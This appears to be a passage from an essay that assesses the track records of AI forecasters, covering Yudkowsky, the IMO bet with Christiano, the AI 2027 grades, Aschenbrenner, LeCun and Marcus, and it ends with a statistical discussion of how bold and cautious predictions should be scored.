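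A deadline matters most for predictions that come true late, because without one a bold claim can stay open until it comes true. In 2023 the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the industry, predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The report marked this as a miss a year later, and the prediction came true only after that. State of AI Report's *Predictions* defends counting late predictions as misses on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

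### Yudkowsky's record

Jotto criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had mocked the Metaculus forecasters for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions" but had not published a competing forecast. Yudkowsky thought it harmful to name particular years and feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, though he conceded that his behaviour implied a median date for AGI well before 2050. He also claimed that events had supported his side of the 2008 debate more than Hanson's. He may be right, but he formed that opinion afterwards, and nobody can score it as a prediction. Jotto gives him credit for making bets, including one with the economist Bryan Caplan.

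A month later Ben Garfinkel (2022), a researcher on AI governance, reviewed Yudkowsky's past predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to judge whether people should give special weight to his view that AI is virtually certain to kill everyone. Two of Garfinkel's six examples were dated predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

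The other four examples are harder to grade. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement whose AI needs little computing power, rewrites its own code and soon takes over the world. AI progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's position better, although Garfinkel points out that Hanson had praised the Cyc project. But Yudkowsky set no deadline, so a future system could still behave as he described. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky treated his early arguments as close to decisive, relied on a theorem about rational choice that may imply little about AI, and never publicly took his mixed record into account. A reader who finds Yudkowsky's reasoning sound won't count the first two as errors.

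Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. In his later reflections, he said he had meant to argue that some dramatic, overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career, and had used the first examples that came to mind. He then realised that he couldn't show they were representative. He also conceded that he had barely defended his main claim, that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to other informed researchers.

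Some readers thought the nanotechnology example no more relevant than a silly school essay, and Yudkowsky has disowned his work from before 2003. Garfinkel stood by the example, replying that very few people of Yudkowsky's age at the time decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it. That seems right, and the old forecast closely resembles the current one. Still, two clear failures are a small sample, and both are more than twenty years old.

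Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that a mixed record comes with original thinking, and that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. He said he would correct Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence but still take the general direction of his views more seriously than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without having unusually reliable probabilities.

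A funder looking for neglected ideas can follow Ngo's advice, but one dividing a budget between AI and pandemics needs to know whether the estimated chance that AI kills everyone is accurate. Rohin Shah, also an AI researcher, gave the example of work to prevent pandemics that could cause extinction. If the chance that AI kills everyone anyway is 99.99%, such work makes a difference in only one case out of 10,000, whereas at 50% it makes a difference in half of them.

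### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky did better in a forecast with clearly defined terms. In November 2021, he and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, discussed when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would perform at gold-medal level. AI systems did so in July 2025, and Christiano accepted the result.

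Both men had thought it unlikely. Christiano decided to treat Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%. On that figure, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, and either would have got a better score, 0.25, by saying 50%. The result was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so a reader who trusted them equally could move to odds of two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. If every AI had failed, the odds would have moved only to about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour (0.92 divided by 0.84). Christiano worked out these updates in advance, but thought it reasonable to update less because neither of them had considered the question carefully.

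Some onlookers gave higher probabilities. One commenter said 30%, and a play-money market on the question stood at 58% until a trader bet it down to 40%. Early prices in a small market are weak evidence, but people could reach a high probability without a theory of superintelligence. A former Olympiad medallist argued from the structure of the contest. He thought specialised programs could already handle most of the geometry, so in some years an AI would need to solve only a couple of the easier remaining problems to have a chance of gold.

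Christiano had warned beforehand that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and would reveal little about the nature of intelligence. But he also said that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. Most commentators are much less clear about what would change their minds.

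Even this bet had an ambiguous deadline. On the market page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that people were unsure whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year, because he and Yudkowsky had used both phrases. If a system had first reached gold-medal level that autumn, people would have disagreed about who won the bet.

The Olympiad was also far from what Yudkowsky and Christiano really disagreed about. They looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take the bigger risk, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky did suggest some candidates, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but under his terms Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was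 about to end.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo makes many of his predictions in the form of a story. In 2021 he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", an account of how AI might develop over the next five years. "He got it all right," writes Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, though he admits some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted didn't happen. Alexander had worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he isn't a neutral judge.

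The first two count as hits if the question is only whether they would happen by the end of 2025, but Kokotajlo expected both about two years later than they happened. His story also gives no probability for each event, so readers can't tell how likely he thought each one was or how much credit he deserves for including it.

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it contains numbers, but it isn't exactly anyone's forecast. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that its authors wanted the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail, and that a specific scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. The timing in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

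The authors published their first grades in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The table lists some of the predictions and outcomes.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
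| Leading company valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

The scenario's writers also chose the measures, filled gaps in the data and decided how to combine the results. They don't seem to have used these choices to raise their score. Averaging all fifteen predictions would have given 75%, but seven were about computing power, so they averaged by category and reported the lower figure. They thought most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, although they admitted that a passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it.

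Some of the grades depend heavily on choices that a reader could dispute. The length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete grew at 66% of the pace shown in a graph the authors had shared. That graph contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace on a corrected curve. The public record should use the first curve because it is the one readers saw. The authors also judged progress to be far behind their prediction for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. One of them explained in a reply on the AI Futures Project blog that they had overestimated uplift at the start, before a trial by METR found that AI tools slowed programmers down. So they were wrong mainly about the situation in early 2025, not about how fast it would change. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's graders said that its 80% score for revenue was an average of revenue, which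 was ahead of the prediction, and valuation, which was behind.

By August 2026 the grade had improved. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate that events are moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, with 75% as their single figure. Part of the improvement may be because they removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-Bench. They name several failed predictions from the 2026 chapters. China has not merged its AI projects, the leading companies are less secure than the scenario predicted, and a survey showed no increase in public attention to AI.

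Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their own forecasts in both directions. Their timelines got longer over 2025, and by early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In August they shortened their forecasts slightly. A consistent forecaster can't expect to revise in one particular direction, so revisions in both directions are a better sign than a date that always moves the same way.

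Kokotajlo also uses the grades to make a new forecast. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, coding should be automated in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. He was struck that three other methods gave nearly the same answer. But all three are ways of setting up the same model, and he guessed the inputs himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate models. He and his colleagues acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

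Lifland has more often used his judgment to adjust his models' results. An earlier model predicted that an AI would outperform the best programmers by December 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for factors the model might have left out. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. A fox would make this kind of adjustment, but the forecast can't be scored yet because the event hasn't happened.

The group's newest forecasts will be harder to grade because they now apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This condition makes them more informative about the technology, but if a company or a government slows development, a missed date won't show that the forecast was wrong.

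### Dated claims about fast progress

Some heads of AI companies have made claims that were easy to check. In 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such claims, rates this one as mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. By mid-2026 Musk was predicting AGI by the end of that year. People who remember only his latest prediction will overlook the earlier failures when they judge his record.

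Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as competently as he could. The prediction was unusually precise, but it didn't come true. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36. McLau's is the only one of the three predictions that can be scored this way, because Musk said only "probably" and Taelin offered a bet without stating a probability.

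The deadline for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is a few months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but has to work out a testable version of it, which it gives about a 6% chance of coming true. It also says it would have been better if Anthropic had predicted intermediate milestones, so that people could judge the forecast well before the deadline.

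Leopold Aschenbrenner made many intermediate predictions in *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of them: three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. Investment in AI grew even faster than he projected. Computing power and algorithms have improved at roughly the rate he predicted, and AI systems do well on tests of office work. His predictions of AGI by 2027 and of a US government AGI project are still open.

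The scorecard marks him wrong for expecting open-source models to fade, because the best of them were only three to six months behind the leading proprietary systems. One reader objected that they were much further behind, and that investors plainly believe in the proprietary companies' advantage. Under the scorecard's criteria, a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the verdict, which makes the grade easier to test than most of the claims in this debate.

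His forecast for revenue has done worse. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (March 2026) called it his clearest miss, because he had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the highest figure Harris could find was $60 billion. One reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially with the deadline still months away. The scorecard cites reports from that spring of at least $25 billion a year for OpenAI and about $19–20 billion for Anthropic, and concludes that revenue is behind his forecast whichever figures are used.

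Both evaluations warrant some caution. Harris had the AI system Claude do the substantive analysis and another AI system, Gemini, criticise it. The scorecard also relied on Claude and drew on Harris's evaluation, so the two are closer to a single assessment than to two independent ones.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) finds that Aschenbrenner's predictions about computing and energy have held up better than his political ones. One would expect this if a trend in computing power supports forecasts about computing and little else.

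### Dated claims by sceptics

Yann LeCun flatly and publicly rejected Musk's 2024 claim, and he was right. But he was clearly wrong in a January 2022 interview, when he said that no system trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that a phone lying on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He set no date, but he said "never", which is as easy to refute as a dated prediction. Language models were answering questions of this kind correctly by the following year.

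Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. Three months later, scores on the MATH benchmark rose far more than forecasters had expected, so his critics can say he was wrong about progress. Marcus was mainly complaining that the systems were unreliable and didn't really understand what they produced, and his supporters can say he was right about reliability. Nobody can settle the dispute because he gave no score that the systems would fail to reach, and no date. Nobody can settle who won the 2008 debate for the same reason.

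He has since been much more precise. For 2025, he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. He was probably right. Three of the tasks call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, so a system would have had to solve five of the other seven to prove him wrong. Judges could still disagree about whether a system had solved some of those seven.

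The odds in the bet, which runs to the end of 2027, also give some indication of how confident the two men were. Brundage gave ten-to-one odds, so he needs about a 91% chance that AI will manage at least eight tasks to break even on average. Marcus profits on average if the chance that it falls short is more than 9%. A win for Marcus would therefore count heavily against Brundage's confidence, but would be much weaker evidence that Marcus was right to be as sceptical as he sounds.

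Sceptics also have an advantage when people only count correct predictions. Someone who predicts every January that AGI won't arrive that year will be right every year until it does, and so wrong at most once. A fair score has to include the stated probability, because someone who is 99% sure each year and someone who is 80% sure get the same count for very different forecasts.

### Forecasters who combine methods

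Samotsvety, the forecasting group that took part in the 2021 benchmark contest, has one of the best general records of anyone discussed here. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, it came first in a major forecasting competition three years in a row, from 2020 to 2022. Its record on AI is much thinner and includes a forecast for the MATH benchmark that was far too low. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* lists the group's probability of AGI by 2030 as about 28%. The Brier score for that forecast will be 0.52 if AGI arrives by then and 0.08 if it doesn't.

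The group also overlaps with the worried commentators, because Lifland is one of its leaders and co-wrote *AI 2027*. His success in competitions counts toward both groups' records, so a reader who cites it as support for both eclectic forecasting and short timelines is using the same evidence twice.

Ajeya Cotra has published her forecasting errors on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her December 2024 forecasts for the end of 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. In January 2026 she made forecasts for the year ahead, and a month later she wrote on the blog that her numbers for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. It isn't clear whether she had overcorrected after the benchmark results or was surprised by a fast start to the year. Because she had written down numbers, she could notice the problem ten months before the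 deadline.

### Why a list of hits or misses isn't a track record

People who compile someone's predictions usually already know how they turned out. Yudkowsky's admirers remember that he took AI seriously early, while Garfinkel collected cases that went badly. The most concrete claims also get graded most often. The scorecard for Aschenbrenner includes a caveat that this favours quantitative claims over the strategic ones that may matter more. Someone who never gives a number may escape criticism, so comparing published mistakes favours people who said less.

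A long list of predictions can also contain less evidence than it seems to. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Most of such a person's forecasts will succeed if AI advances quickly and fail if it stalls. Twenty forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. So when most of a commentator's predictions for 2025 come true, that mainly shows they were right about the overall speed of progress.

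The remaining problem is that a bold forecaster can have both more hits and more false alarms than a cautious one. Suppose a list contains 100 possible dramatic events, of which 20 happen. One commentator predicts 50 of the 100, another predicts ten, and a third predicts none.

| | Bold | Cautious | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (predicted and happened) | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| False alarms (predicted, didn't happen) | 34 | 4 | 0 |
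| Misses (happened, not predicted) | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Correctly left out | 46 | 76 | 80 |
| Share of the 20 events predicted | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Share of predictions that came true | 32% | 60% | – |
| Share of all 100 judged correctly | 62% | 82% | 80% |

An admirer of the bold commentator can accurately list 16 successes, more than twice as many as the cautious one has, while a critic can accurately list 34 failures. The overall share of correct judgments doesn't show who predicts better either, because a commentator who never predicts that anything will happen scores 80%, far higher than the bold one.

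The bold and the cautious commentator are about equally good at telling which events will happen. Psychologists measure this ability by comparing how often a person predicts events that happen with how often they predict events that don't. The bold commentator predicts 80% of the events that happen and 42.5% of those that don't, while the cautious one predicts 30% and 5%. On the usual assumption of bell-shaped distributions, the two rates are 1.03 standard deviations apart for the bold commentator and 1.12 for the cautious one. The commentators differ mostly in how much evidence they want before predicting something.

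Which commentator is more useful depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a miss does *c* times as much harm as a false alarm, the bold commentator's errors do 34 + 4*c* units of harm and the cautious one's do 4 + 14*c*, where one unit is the harm from a false alarm. The totals are equal when *c* is 3, so people for whom a miss is more than three times as harmful as a false alarm should prefer the bold commentator. This calculation requires a complete list of the events each commentator considered, including those they didn't predict, and hardly any public commentator on AI keeps one.
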